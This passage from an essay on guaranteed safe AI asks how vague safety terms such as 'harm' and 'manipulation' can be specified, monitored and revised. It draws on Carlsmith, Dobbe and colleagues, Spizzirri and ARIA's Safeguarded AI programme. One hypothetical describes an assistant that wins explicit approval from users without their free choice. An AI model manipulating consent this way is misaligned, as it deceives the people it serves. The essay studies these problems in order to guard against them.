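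Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says more explicitly in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that there may be no correct answer. He describes much of philosophy as extending concepts from familiar cases to strange ones. Philosophers compare general principles with intuitions about particular cases and adjust both until they fit. He suggests that even if no way of doing this is objectively correct, people may still want AI systems to do it in the way people would endorse on reflection. This is why he calls it "human-like" philosophy and not simply "good" philosophy. Different people might endorse different methods, a problem he compares to the question of whose values an AI should follow.

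Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to know how people would extend a concept, and thinks it will be harder to make them act on that knowledge. His main example is manipulation. A system that predicts people's reactions far better than people do must constantly decide which ways of influencing them are acceptable. It can't always ask, because the case may be too complicated to explain, there may be no time, or the system may know that the person would say yes to one wording and no to another.

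He proposes training systems on good examples of people extending a concept while working on a practical problem, which he thinks would be more useful than most academic papers. He also wants researchers to study what happens to a system's values when it reflects on them. But philosophy, and especially ethics, has no experimental results to check against, so it will be difficult to tell whether the training has worked.

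Carlsmith doesn't think every strange case is dangerous. Concepts need to withstand only as much optimisation as a system applies to them, and the worst behaviour, such as killing everyone, is easy to classify. He also suggests that whatever makes something an edge case often also makes it matter less. For example, someone who values life need not care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. That seems right about the pattern, but it doesn't apply to the technician's wired hand. The hand is an edge case because of what it is made of, and she may need it as much as her other hand.

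Neither proposal combines easily with a safety proof. If the system changes what "harm" means while running, the verifier's result applies to a definition that is no longer in use. One compromise would let the AI extend a prohibition by itself but never relax one. It could immediately treat the wired hand as part of the technician, and a committee could later reverse that extension, but the original limit on harm would stay in place throughout. The compromise would fail if stopping were dangerous, as when the ventilation needs a signal every hour.

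### Asking the people affected

Engineers, committees and AI systems might decide the case without consulting the technician. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that defining safety is partly a political task and that those affected should help set the definition. They use "vagueness" for every sort of unclarity about what safety means, including what philosophers call open texture. They pair each of three theories of vagueness with the kind of feedback it encourages designers to seek. The middle column below applies the theories to the wired hand.

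| Theory | Is the wired hand part of the technician? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is an answer, but nobody knows it yet | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | The world gives no objective basis for preferring one definition to another | Let people refuse the system |
| Semantic indeterminism | It depends on what a community agrees to call part of a person | Measure whether outcomes are fair across groups |

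These pairings are fairly loose. Someone could believe that every word has a hidden sharp boundary and still think people should be able to refuse facial recognition. But the table does show a common mistake, which is to only collect more data on preferences, as if the answer already existed. Dobbe and colleagues call the situation where it does exist normative uncertainty, and distinguish it from normative indeterminacy, where no standard or consensus exists yet.

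They think designers need all three kinds of feedback, and add a fourth, dissent, meaning deliberate objections unlike anything the system has received before. Dissent comes close to providing what a monitor can't. A technician who objects that the model has no variable for wired hands has found a gap that comparing readings with predictions wouldn't reveal.

Dobbe and colleagues identify a dilemma at each of four stages of development. When the interested parties first define the problem, they have to include enough people for the result to be legitimate while still reaching a decision. When designers choose the model's variables, they may leave out something people need to argue about, or record something they should not. For example, a variable for artificial limbs would protect the technician but also put a medical fact about her into the laboratory's database. During optimisation, a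 system may meet its written requirements and still behave badly in practice. After deployment, people need both a way to complain and a way to leave.

The framework is better at showing where disputes will arise than at settling them. If technicians want wired hands to count and the owners do not, it gives no rule for choosing between them, although it does require keeping open the option of not building the system. It offers little immediate help with a new case at three in the morning. It seems most useful before deployment and at the committee's later review, when the people who bear the risk can challenge a provisional decision.

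### Are the guarantees still worth having?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can write sound specifications for broad predicates about people. A sound model of a building can overestimate how hot a room might get and still support a useful proof. Nobody knows how to build a similar overestimate of how a conversation might affect someone's mind. A useful specification would have to let an AI change a person's opinions without manipulating her, but one cautious enough to cover every reading of "manipulate" might forbid the AI to speak. Critics also ask why a system with a real guarantee would need a run-time monitor.

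Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more general argument. It concerns methods that optimise an AI system towards a formal representation of human values, such as a reward function or a written constitution. Spizzirri argues that none of them can, on its own, keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations, for three reasons:

- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.
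- Values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale.
- Any fixed encoding of values will misfit situations that the system itself brings about.

The last point, which Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, is the most relevant to safety predicates. Developers might train an assistant to obtain consent, meaning explicit approval, before it does anything important. The assistant might then become so good at winning trust that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. The word "consent" could cover both explicit approval and free choice because the two usually occurred together, much as with the word "mother", but here the AI gets explicit approval without a free choice.

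Spizzirri criticizes the main ways of training AI systems on human values, not guaranteed safe AI, so only part of the argument applies to guaranteed safe AI. A safety specification doesn't have to represent all human values. A limit on stirring speed, for example, doesn't require ranking liberty against mercy. The extended frame problem does apply, because a formula for Harm is also a fixed encoding. But examples about consent and transparency don't show that every encoding will fit badly. It is hard to imagine an AI changing what it means for a beaker to have room for another 50 millilitres.

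Spizzirri argues that if developers keep updating the encoding, they only produce "a moving trap", since each new version is open to the next conceptual shift. That objection would be decisive against a definition meant to last forever. But a definition with an expiry date has to fit only until the next revision, so its success depends largely on whether people can revise definitions faster than AI systems create cases that break them. Spizzirri claims only that existing methods have limits, not that they are useless.

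Defenders of guaranteed safe AI largely accept the point about conversation. They recommend proofs for domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and don't propose to prove that a chatbot is harmless. For example, a machine that makes DNA needs no definition of "dangerous" if it produces only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can object to them. They include the monitor because a guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true.

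The argument about visible assumptions is good, but it covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. An auditor can object to the laboratory's limits on intake but not to the assumption that all hands are flesh, because it isn't written anywhere in the model. The defenders' case is strongest where engineers designed the things that the predicates describe.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards such domains since November 2025. ARIA attributed the change to the pace of AI progress and said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, so it was not conceding that predicates such as "harm" are impossible to define. The restated thesis adds that timely international agreement on requiring verified gatekeepers for powerful AI had become less likely. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Facilities such as power and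 water systems were once connected by dedicated wires but now use the internet, and the firewall would protect those connections.

The programme, which Ammann now directs, has committed £22 million of its £59 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. It has cancelled a planned call for applications that control physical systems. Physical systems remain a longer-term aim, and the thesis lists robots in human environments among the possible applications. It also includes research on how people with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. Ammann hopes this work will produce specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".
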